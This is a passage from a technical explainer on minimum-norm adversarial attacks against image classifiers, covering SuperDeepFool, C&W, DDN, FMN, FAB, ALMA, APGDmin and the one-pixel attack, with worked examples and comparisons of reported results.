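The third step treats the boundary as a plane through DeepFool's end point and projects the original image onto that plane. DeepFool also uses a plane, but projects from its latest point. A final line search shrinks the perturbation until the perturbed image lies on the boundary.

On the parabola, starting from (0, 0.5), the algorithm computes the normal at DeepFool's end point, which is past the boundary, and gets (1, 2.75). The projection has length 1.121 and still changes the label, so the loop ends. The line search then shortens it to 0.858, which matches the true minimum to three decimals.

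Starting from (0, 0), SuperDeepFool does not shorten the perturbation, because it is already parallel to the normal. Starting slightly off the axis, at (0, 0.01), hardly helps. One projection gives a successful perturbation, so the loop stops, and the line search leaves a length of 1.97, although the true distance is 1.31. The weakness is in the stopping rule, which repeats the loop only when a projection undoes the label change and does not check whether a shorter perturbation might exist.

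#### How many steps of each kind?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues define a family of attacks, SDF(m, n), which alternate m DeepFool steps with n projections. The version above is SDF(∞, 1), because it takes DeepFool steps until the label changes. They compare the variants on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.15 |
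| SDF(1, 1) | 22 | 0.13 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 26 | 0.14 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 30 | 0.11 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 32 | 0.10 |

SDF(∞, 1) cut the median distance by a third but needed more than twice as many gradients. Three projections in a row did worse than one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that this is because each projection shortens the perturbation and can undo the progress of the DeepFool steps towards the boundary.

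#### What the propositions guarantee

The paper supports the method with three propositions. The first is that DeepFool's own steps converge under a stated condition, which depends on how the pixels are scaled. The proof uses a different condition, that L times the distance to the boundary is less than μ², which also depends on the scaling.

The second concerns the projection step. For a differentiable classifier, repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient at its end point or shrink it to zero, because each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient. If the angle keeps returning to some value above zero, these repeated reductions make the length tend to zero. Otherwise the angle itself tends to zero. The proof does not show that the end point stays on the boundary in either case. In the parabola example, a second projection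 changes the length by less than 0.001 and leaves the gap at −0.019.

According to the third proposition, which the paper takes from earlier work, the gradient at a picture close enough to the boundary points in nearly the same direction as the normal at the nearest boundary point. For any angle, there is a distance within which the two directions differ by less than that angle. The proposition assumes a continuous gradient and a single nearest point. It doesn't specify the distance, so we can't use it to tell whether a given photograph is close enough.

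Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that they have guarantees for each kind of step in SuperDeepFool on its own but not for the complete algorithm, so the case for it is mainly experimental.

### How much shorter are the perturbations?

SuperDeepFool's median distance was smaller than DeepFool's on every network in the paper for which it reports both. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer.

| Network | DeepFool: median ℓ2 | Gradients | SuperDeepFool: median ℓ2 | Gradients |
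|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 | 14 | 0.09 | 25 |
| ViT-B-16 (CIFAR-10) | 0.29 | 19 | 0.10 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 | 23 | 0.09 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, hardened (ImageNet) | 1.36 | 34 | 0.80 | 49 |
| Hardened network (MNIST) | 5.31 | 43 | 1.37 | 52 |

DeepFool's median perturbation is 1.7 times as large as SuperDeepFool's on the hardened ImageNet network and almost four times as large on the MNIST network. SuperDeepFool needs between a fifth and four-fifths more computation than DeepFool, a modest increase compared with the hundreds or thousands of gradient computations that many other attacks use.

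DeepFool's perturbation can be larger than necessary because it stops too far past the decision boundary or because it heads in the wrong direction. The paper reports results for both attacks with and without a final line search, on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network and three hardened ones, so its data can show how much each cause contributes.

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool | SuperDeepFool with line search |
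|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hardened network A | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Hardened network B | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Hardened network C | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The line search alone shortens DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%. The factor of 1.02 accounts for about two percentage points of that, and overshoot accounts for the rest. The gap between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool that remains after the line search comes from the perturbation's direction. DeepFool's perturbation is still 78% longer than SuperDeepFool's for WRN-28-10, but only 9% longer for network C. A line search is worth adding to DeepFool because it takes only a few forward passes, but it does not correct the direction.

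DeepFool's distance on WRN-28-10 is 0.26 in the first table and 0.19 in the second, even without the line search. The paper does not explain the difference, so the improvement on this network could be a factor of two or nearly three.

SuperDeepFool also improves the angles, but not to the ideal. Its cosines are 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, which correspond to angles of about 44 and 37 degrees. Some of the remaining angle may come from creases in the boundary, and some from the loop stopping at its first success.

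The angle may also overstate how much smaller DeepFool's perturbation could be. If the boundary of WRN-28-10 were flat, DeepFool's cosine of 0.21 would put the nearest boundary point at about a fifth of its perturbation size of 0.16, or 0.03. No attack in the paper got below 0.09 on that network. Either the boundary curves considerably over these short distances, or all the attacks missed much closer points.

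#### Is SuperDeepFool's distance the minimum?

ALMA, an attack built on a general method for constrained optimisation, found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool on at least two networks. On the hardened MNIST network, ALMA's median perturbation was 1.26 and SuperDeepFool's was 1.37, though ALMA used 1,000 gradient computations per picture and SuperDeepFool used 52. On hardened network A, the medians were 0.71 and 0.73. The paper's claim that SuperDeepFool "consistently" achieves the best minimum-norm perturbations is a little too strong, even by its own figures.

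In the same paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested SuperDeepFool within AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for measuring a network's accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. They replaced the slowest attack with SuperDeepFool and ran the new set on six hardened CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It needed 1.3 to 2.9 times fewer gradient computations. On four networks it found perturbations that the original set had missed, lowering the measured accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points. On one network it missed some that the original set had found, and the measured accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

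A WRN-28-10 network trained on SuperDeepFool's perturbations had a median distance of 1.01, measured with SuperDeepFool, compared with 0.73 for one trained on perturbations from DDN, another minimum-norm attack. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5, the first network's advantage was much smaller, with 68.1% accuracy against 67.5%.

There is independent evidence that DeepFool performs poorly, but less that SuperDeepFool performs well. Cinà and colleagues scored ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 networks on a scale where 100 means always matching the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. DeepFool scored 40.6 in one software library and 32.3 in another, while the best attacks scored about 93. They did not test SuperDeepFool, so the SuperDeepFool figures above come from its inventors.

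### An error that varies between networks

The amount by which DeepFool's distances exceed the true ones varies, so it can distort comparisons between networks in either direction. If the distances were always twice the true ones, researchers could still use them to rank networks.

In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, most of the apparent benefit of max-pooling as a defence came from a growing error in DeepFool. They trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Adding the layer raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool. On MobileNet, a smaller network, the median rose from 0.51 to 0.95 with DeepFool and from 0.20 to 0.23 with SuperDeepFool.

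The ImageNet results show the opposite distortion. The hardened ResNet-50's median distance is 4.4 times that of the ordinary one when measured with DeepFool, but about nine times when measured with SuperDeepFool, so DeepFool makes this hardening look about half as effective.

When they criticised the fast gradient sign method in 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness. The warning also applies to DeepFool.

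### Pixels outside the valid range

So far, every error has made DeepFool's distance too long. Ignoring the valid pixel range can make it too short.

Suppose a classifier has the linear gap 2.8 − 2x_1 − x_2, which equals 0.5 for a picture at (0.9, 0.5). DeepFool takes a step of (0.2, 0.1), with length 0.224, and ends at (1.1, 0.6), which is not a valid picture because pixel values can't exceed 1. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (1, 0.8), at a distance of 0.316. DeepFool's answer is correct for the problem that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posed, which doesn't limit pixel values, but it is 29% below the true distance for real pictures. An unclipped DeepFool distance is therefore not a valid upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial picture.

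Clipping the result to (1, 0.6) makes it a real picture but leaves a gap of 0.2, so the classifier assigns the original label again. Clipping never lengthens a perturbation. If the label is still changed after clipping, the clipped distance is an upper bound on the minimal distance. Otherwise, the attack has failed on that picture or has to continue.

Croce and Hein describe DeepFool as projecting onto the linearised boundary and then clipping. In this example, repeating that procedure moves towards the right point slowly, because the first entry is stuck at its limit and each further step closes only a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten more steps, 11% of the gap remains. Their own attack directly computes the nearest point on the plane within the valid range, which takes one step here.

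The minimal valid perturbation in this example, (0.1, 0.3), is not perpendicular to the boundary. Its cosine with the normal (2, 1) is 0.71 because the first entry has reached its limit. When some entries are at their limits, the perpendicularity condition applies only to the others.

The problem is probably worst on MNIST, where most pixels are pure black. An unrestricted attack can lower the logit gap by making some of them darker than black, which is impossible in a real image.

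## How do later attacks find smaller dense perturbations?

SuperDeepFool shortens DeepFool's perturbation after the label has changed. Other attacks account for the perturbation's total length at every step. Some add the length to the quantity they minimise, some limit it with a radius they keep adjusting, and one pulls each new point back towards the original picture.

Suppose a picture has a logit gap of 2, the boundary is flat, and the gradient of the gap has length 5. A move of length t in the best direction leaves a gap of 2 − 5t, so the distance to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4. DeepFool finds this distance exactly, apart from its factor of 1.02. The later attacks reach the same answer, but their methods cope better with curved boundaries.

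### Carlini and Wagner: a weight on misclassification

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty idea of Szegedy and colleagues but changed the loss, the optimiser and the treatment of pixel limits. Their ℓ2 attack, usually called C&W, minimises

‖δ‖² + c × max(logit gap at x + δ, 0).

The second term is positive while the classifier still gives the original label, and zero once the label has changed. For a targeted attack, the gap is the highest non-target logit minus the target logit. Here a large c favours changing the label, the opposite of its effect in the attack of Szegedy and colleagues.

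In the example, the attack minimises t² + c × max(2 − 5t, 0). Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2t − 5c, which is zero at t = 2.5c.

| Weight c | Best t | Remaining gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 1.5 | label unchanged |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 1 | label unchanged |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | on the boundary |

The attack reaches the boundary only if the weight is at least 0.16. Raising it further does not lengthen the perturbation in this example, because past the boundary only the length term remains, and it pushes the point back.

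On a real network, a large weight can make the search settle on a distant part of the boundary, because the first gradient steps reduce the gap as fast as possible, almost regardless of the perturbation's length. C&W therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest weight that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner found that the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best weight in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

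The critical weight in the example is 2 × gap / (gradient length)², so it differs from picture to picture. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best weights on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

#### The loss and the pixel limits

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap after testing seven losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gave perturbations about 25% longer on MNIST. Losses based on probabilities work badly because a confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original picture. For one such loss, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight on the loss large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. Logits change much more steadily between the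 original picture and the adversarial example.

To keep the pixels valid, the attack writes the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the attack doesn't need clipping, which can undo a label change in DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner also round the result to 8-bit values. If rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

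The ℓ∞ version needs a different length term. The gradient of ‖δ‖∞ affects only the largest entry, so gradient descent alternates between two entries, lowering one while the other grows, and makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 whenever all entries are below it, until the attack fails.

#### Cost and results

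C&W requires a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each. That takes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes, or 400,000 queries, for one image and one target class. Most of this computation was unnecessary, since 1,000 steps were enough to get within 5% of the optimum in 92% of cases. Users must also choose the number of search rounds and steps, the initial weight and the learning rate.

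Carlini and Wagner reported a mean distance of 0.17 for their attack (C&W) on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for their reimplementation of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, used another implementation of DeepFool, and obtained 0.15 for C&W and 0.18 for DeepFool. Much of the original fivefold advantage therefore probably came from the DeepFool implementation. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, WRN-28-10, Rony and colleagues still found a nearly fourfold difference, with 0.13 for C&W and 0.51 for DeepFool.

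### DDN: a radius instead of a weight

Rony and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, and add a step of fixed length to the perturbation: δ ← δ + α × g/‖g‖.
2. If the current point has a new label, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
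3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, so that the new point is x + ε × δ/‖δ‖, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05. In the example, suppose the perturbation already points in the right direction and has length 0.42.

| Updates made | Radius | Label changed? | Next factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.420 | yes | 0.95 |
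| 1 | 0.399 | no | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.419 | yes | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.398 | no | 1.05 |

Each pair of one decrease and one increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radius falls by 0.25% per pair. After 38 updates it is 0.4005, almost exactly the true distance.

The rescaling also corrects the perturbation's direction. It cancels the part of the gradient step that runs along δ, so the step only turns the perturbation. The turning stops when the gradient points along δ, which is the perpendicularity condition that DeepFool's perturbations often fail to meet.

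This can also move the attack away from a bad boundary point. On the parabola with gap 2 − x_1 − x_2², SuperDeepFool started from (0, 0.01) and stopped at a distance of 1.97, although the nearest boundary point is 1.31 away. DDN's perturbation also starts almost parallel to the x_1-axis. But once the radius exceeds about 0.5, the gap is smaller on either side of the axis than on it, so the gradient steps turn the perturbation towards the nearer boundary point. From exactly (0, 0), the gradient has no component perpendicular to the axis, so DDN would stay on it.

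#### Cost and results

A DDN iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 iterations use 200 queries. Rony and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, with a step size α that falls from 1 to 0.01. They chose γ so that 100 decreases in a row would shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, close to the smallest change that survives rounding to 8 bits.

The next table gives their mean ℓ2 distances over successful attacks, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

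| Dataset | DeepFool | C&W | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.97 (98) | 1.40 (54,007) | 1.46 (100) | 1.42 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.180 (25) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.150 (100) | 0.148 (1,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.380 (41) | 0.469 (21,309) | 0.383 (100) | 0.362 (1,000) |

With 100 iterations, DDN's mean perturbation was within 5% of C&W's on MNIST and smaller on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, attacking 1,000 images took DDN less than 10 minutes and C&W more than 35 hours. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images, and its mean perturbation excludes those failures.

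On ImageNet, DDN with 1,000 iterations has a smaller mean perturbation than DeepFool but a larger median, at 0.32 compared with 0.27. Rounding may explain the larger median. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's pictures to 8-bit values at every iteration, a step they do not mention for DeepFool. If a perturbation of length 0.3 were spread evenly over their 299 × 299 pictures, each entry would change by 0.0006. Rounding to 8 bits erases changes smaller than about 0.002, so it would erase the whole perturbation.

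### FMN: a radius for every norm

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms in the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which follows the gradient of the logit gap instead of cross-entropy and uses three rules to adjust the radius.

- **Before the first success:** ε = ‖δ‖_p + gap / ‖gradient of the gap‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp.
- **After a failure, if an earlier point succeeded:** ε ← ε × (1 + γ).
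- **After a success:** ε ← ε × (1 − γ), or the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The first rule adds DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance to the current length of the perturbation. In the example, it gives 0 + 2/5 = 0.4 immediately, so FMN needs no initial radius. If the boundary were flat, the rule would leave the point on it, because the rule adds nothing once the gap is zero. FMN has no equivalent of DeepFool's factor of 1.02, so it relies on curvature or numerical error to cross the boundary.

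FMN then takes a normalised gradient step, δ ← δ − α × g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the gap, projects δ onto the ball of radius ε, and clips the pixels. Projection shortens a perturbation only if it is longer than ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to length ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that this forced rescaling hinders the search in other norms, especially sparse ones.

The factor γ also shrinks during the run. At step k of K it is

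γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

With γ_0 = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, the radius changes by about 5% per step at first and by 0.01% at the end, whereas DDN's radius keeps oscillating around the boundary in 5% steps.

#### Cost and results

Each FMN iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. Pintor and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 iterations, but its ℓ2 version came within 10% of its final distance after 7 to 28 iterations on three hardened CIFAR-10 networks and after 190 on one hardened MNIST network. The user sets the number of iterations, the initial γ and the initial step size α.

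Pintor and colleagues claim a clear advantage for FMN over earlier attacks only in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and call its ℓ2 results comparable. In ℓ1, FMN's median distance on one hardened CIFAR-10 network was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ2, DDN still found smaller perturbations on the difficult MNIST network, with a median distance of 0.79 compared with 0.94 for FMN. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN on such networks.

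### FAB: projecting the original picture as well

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein is the later attack most similar to DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it linearises the boundaries at the current point x_i and chooses the nearest one, a plane π, but it then does several things that DeepFool does not.

First, it projects onto the plane π within the valid pixel range instead of clipping afterwards. This projection takes about as long as sorting the entries. If no valid image lies on π, the attack moves to the corner of the valid region closest to the plane.

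Second, it projects two points onto π, the current point and the original picture, and takes a weighted average:

x_{i+1} = (1 − α)(x_i + ηδ_i) + α(x + ηδ_orig).

Here δ_i and δ_orig are the steps that take x_i and x to the plane. The factor η, slightly above 1, helps the new point to cross the boundary, and the attack clips the result to the valid range. The weight is

α = ‖δ_i‖ / (‖δ_i‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), but never more than α_max.

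When x_i is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack gives most of the weight to the current point, because the linear approximation holds only near that point.

Third, FAB continues after it finds an adversarial point. It records the point x_{i+1}, steps back toward the original picture x, to 0.9x_{i+1} + 0.1x, and starts the next iteration from there. After the last iteration, it uses three forward passes to search the line between the best point and x for a closer crossing of the decision boundary.

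In the earlier example with a horizontal boundary at height 0.4, DeepFool moved from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0) and then to (0.3, 0.4), a perturbation of length 0.5. Continuing from (0.3, 0) with α_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05, FAB produces these successful points:

| Iteration | Point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.270, 0.420) | 0.499 |
| 2 | (0.230, 0.402) | 0.463 |
| 3 | (0.189, 0.403) | 0.446 |

The sideways part shrinks every time, and the length approaches the true distance of 0.4.

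#### Cost and settings

Each iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations from each of ten starting points use about 3,000 queries. The backward pass must compute a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of time and memory with 1,000 classes. For such datasets, Croce and Hein use a version that targets one high-scoring alternative class per run but counts any change of label as a success.

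FAB has no step size to tune, but it does have the parameters α_max, η, the number of iterations and the number of random restarts. Croce and Hein used α_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and α_max = 0.05 and η = 1.3 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

#### Results

Croce and Hein tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five ℓ2 budgets each. Average accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts. In a separate test on a hardened MNIST network, FAB improved on DeepFool even without the step back, and the step back and the restarts each helped further.

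Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes no labels. It also leaves FAB's path unchanged, as it does DeepFool's, because the gap and its gradient grow by the same factor. This matters for some defences, because attacks on the cross-entropy loss can fail on networks with scaled-up logits, where the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This is a form of gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist nearby.

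Croce and Hein demonstrated this by comparing FAB with projected gradient descent (PGD) on a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD is a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss and projects the result back into the permitted ball after each step. It left the network with 90.2% accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD lowered accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB lowered it to 0.3% on the original network. DDN also follows the cross-entropy gradient, and normalising that gradient does not help once it is zero.

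### ALMA and primal-dual attacks: learning the weight during the run

C&W starts a new search for every weight it tries. An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight as it goes. In its textbook form, it minimises

‖δ‖² + (1/2ρ) × [max(0, μ + ρ × gap)² − μ²],

and then updates the weight μ, called the multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + ρ × gap).

While the gap is positive, the multiplier grows and the next minimisation puts more emphasis on changing the label. If the perturbation goes too far, the gap is negative and the multiplier falls. In the flat example with ρ = 0.08, the method proceeds like this:

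| Round | μ before | Best t | Remaining gap | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

The remaining distance halves each round, and the multiplier approaches 0.16, the weight that C&W has to find by binary search. This idealised version approaches the boundary without crossing it, so a real attack has to overshoot the boundary to change the label.

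*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook augmented Lagrangian method is too inefficient to compete with existing attacks, partly because it has to finish a full minimisation before each update of the multiplier. The paper's attack, ALMA, updates both the perturbation and the multiplier at every iteration. It also smooths the multiplier with a moving average and adapts the learning rate to the distance it is minimising.

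Like C&W but unlike DeepFool, ALMA minimises the total distance from the original picture. It also works with measures other than ℓ1 and ℓ2, including CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference, and SSIM and LPIPS, which estimate how similar two pictures look. DeepFool's step formula does not readily extend to these measures.

ALMA needs a larger query budget than DeepFool. Scionis and colleagues let each attack run for up to 500 iterations, or 1,000 queries, and their procedure for dividing queries among ℓ2 attacks gave ALMA the full 1,000.

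Their pool also contains two primal-dual attacks, primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) for ℓ2 and primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) for all four measures. A primal-dual method generally alternates between two small steps, changing the perturbation to lower ‖δ‖ + μ × gap and then raising μ if the gap is still positive. Unlike C&W, it needs no restarts, and unlike DeepFool, it takes the perturbation's total length into account, but the user has to choose step sizes for both updates.

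Proximal methods handle a norm that is not differentiable everywhere by solving a small optimization problem, which balances reducing the perturbation's norm against staying close to the current perturbation. For ℓ1, the solution moves every entry towards zero by the same amount and sets entries with magnitudes below that amount to exactly zero.

### How much do the settings matter?

Pintor and colleagues measured how strongly these attacks depend on their settings. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per picture, with different settings or starting points, and kept the shortest perturbation for each picture. Then they repeated the comparison with a single setting for the whole dataset. These are the median ℓ2 distances for two hardened CIFAR-10 networks:

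| Attack | Network 1, tuned per picture | Network 1, one setting | Network 2, tuned per picture | Network 2, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

When the settings are tuned for each picture, the largest distance is at most 10% larger than the smallest. With a single setting, it is 30% larger than the smallest on the first network and 50% larger on the second. Some of this difference may come from keeping the best of fewer runs. Still, on these networks the choice of settings affected the distance more than the choice of attack did.

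#### HO-FMN

One response is to automate the tuning. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, but left the radius update unchanged. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) developed this into a complete search procedure.

For each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, the tuning procedure first runs FMN with a few randomly chosen settings and records the median distance for each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses settings with a low predicted median or a highly uncertain prediction. After a fixed number of trials, the procedure keeps the settings with the smallest median.

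Mura and colleagues also replaced FMN's normalised gradient step with the steepest step of length 1 in the chosen norm. In ℓ∞, this step changes every entry by the same amount. FMN's original step spreads an ℓ2 length of 1 over all the entries, about 0.018 each on CIFAR-10, so Pintor and colleagues had to use initial step sizes between 10 and 1,000. HO-FMN also drops FMN's first-order estimate of the radius, which would need an extra gradient whenever the loss is not the logit gap. In preliminary tests, the estimate sped up the first steps but hardly changed the final distance.

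Mura and colleagues report smaller perturbations on 12 hardened networks "without requiring any additional tuning". The user has no settings to tune by hand, but the method still needs an automated search for them. Each trial is a complete FMN run on a set of validation pictures, and the search has to be repeated for each new network. Two losses, three optimisers and three schedules would already give 18 combinations to search.

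#### APGDmin

Scionis and colleagues (2026) instead adapted Auto-PGD (APGD), a fixed-budget version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD is part of AutoAttack.

Their version, APGDmin, searches for the smallest perturbation in a single run:

1. It sets the first radius with the same first-order estimate as FMN.
2. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. After a failure, it enlarges the radius. The size of these changes follows a cosine schedule, as in FMN.
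3. It multiplies the step size by the ratio of the new radius to the old one. If the radius falls from 0.42 to 0.399, the step also becomes 5% shorter, so it stays in proportion to the ball.
4. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example found so far.

In ℓ1, APGDmin also projects onto the ball and the valid pixel range together, whereas FMN projects onto the ball first and then clips to the pixel range. DeepFool has neither a radius nor a way to continue from its best result.

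Even with automatic step sizes, the attack's result depends on where it starts. Scionis and colleagues therefore run APGDmin from the original picture and from up to five random starting points, with further runs targeting the nine highest-scoring incorrect classes. For each picture, they keep the smallest perturbation from any run.

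## How can changing one pixel change the predicted class?

The attacks in the previous sections can change every pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced an attack that changes only one, and showed that it could fool small convolutional networks on roughly a quarter to a third of ordinary test photographs. Researchers still only partly understand why this works.

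### The problem

Before a network gives its answer, it turns its logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Let f_t(x) be the probability of class t for the picture x. For a target class t, the attack tries to solve this problem:

maximise f_t(x + δ), subject to δ changing at most one pixel.

The one-pixel attack can change its pixel to any valid colour, because its constraint counts pixels rather than individual colour values and doesn't limit the size of the change. This makes it a fixed-budget attack, with an ℓ0 budget of one pixel. No smaller change is possible in ℓ0, so a successful attack gives the exact ℓ0 distance from that picture to the nearest one the model classifies differently, whereas a success by DeepFool or C&W gives only an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance.

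For a greyscale picture with n pixels, the permitted changes form n lines through the point that represents the picture, each parallel to one axis. In a colour picture each pixel has three values, so each line becomes a three-dimensional slice. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 such slices in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the attack has to find a place where one of them crosses the decision boundary.

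A gradient is a poor guide here because pixel positions are discrete and the attack makes large changes to pixel values. Su and colleagues therefore used a black-box search, which needs only the network's output probabilities. It also works on classifiers that have no gradient.

### Differential evolution

Differential evolution is a general-purpose optimiser that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by trial and error. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.

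1. Create 400 random candidates. Positions are equally likely anywhere in the picture, and colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Apply each candidate to the original picture and run the network. The candidate's fitness is the probability of the target class.
3. For each candidate, the parent, pick three candidates a, b and c at random and create a child: child = a + 0.5 × (b − c).
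4. Run the network on the child's picture. If the child has a higher fitness than its parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, and stop early if the target's probability exceeds 50%.

Suppose the three candidates are a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b = (20, 18, 120, 60, 30) and c = (14, 10, 180, 20, 70). Half the difference between b and c is (3, 4, −30, 20, −20), and adding this to a gives the child (13, 16, 170, 60, 70). The child changes a pixel near the one a changes, and gives it a slightly different colour from a's. If the network assigns the target class a probability of 0.12 with the child's change and 0.08 with its parent's, the child replaces the parent.

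The differences between candidates set the size of the steps. The candidates start far apart, so the steps are long at first. As the candidates cluster around promising pixels and colours, the steps shrink and the search becomes finer. Each child competes only with its own parent, so a few good candidates cannot quickly take over the population, and the search is less likely to settle too early on one pixel.

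Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign, a + 0.5 × (b + c), where standard differential evolution has a minus. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, because *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) repeats it but describes the term as the "difference" between two candidates. Taken literally, the plus would ruin the search. The child in the example would become (27, 26, 350, 80, 140), with a red value far above the maximum of 255. If all the candidates had gathered near the pixel at (16, 16), their children would land near (32, 32), in the corner opposite the origin, instead of close by.

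For ImageNet pictures, Su and colleagues ran an untargeted search with the same population size and number of generations. The fitness was the probability of the true class, with lower values being better, and the search stopped early once that probability fell below 5%.

### A small sample of 17 billion changes

A 32 × 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, and with 256 levels each of red, green and blue, a pixel can take 16,777,216 colours. That gives about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Trying them all at 10,000 pictures per second would take about 20 days for a single photograph.

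Su and colleagues report that on three CIFAR-10 networks, the attack used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per adversarial picture, or 31 to 50 generations. Each evaluation is one query to the network. Even 20,000 evaluations cover only about one in 860,000 of the possible one-pixel changes.

Such a small sample can be enough because the search only needs to find a change that gives another class the highest score, not the best such change. Slightly different colours usually have similar effects, so successful candidates tend to come in groups. But when a search fails, a successful candidate may still exist among the billions of untested ones, and ruling that out requires an exhaustive search or a proof.

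The search needs many more queries than gradient attacks do. DDN used 200 per picture, while one full run of differential evolution uses about 40,000. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for every other class, and counted an untargeted attack as successful if any of the nine worked. One picture could therefore take up to 360,000 queries.

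### How often did it work?

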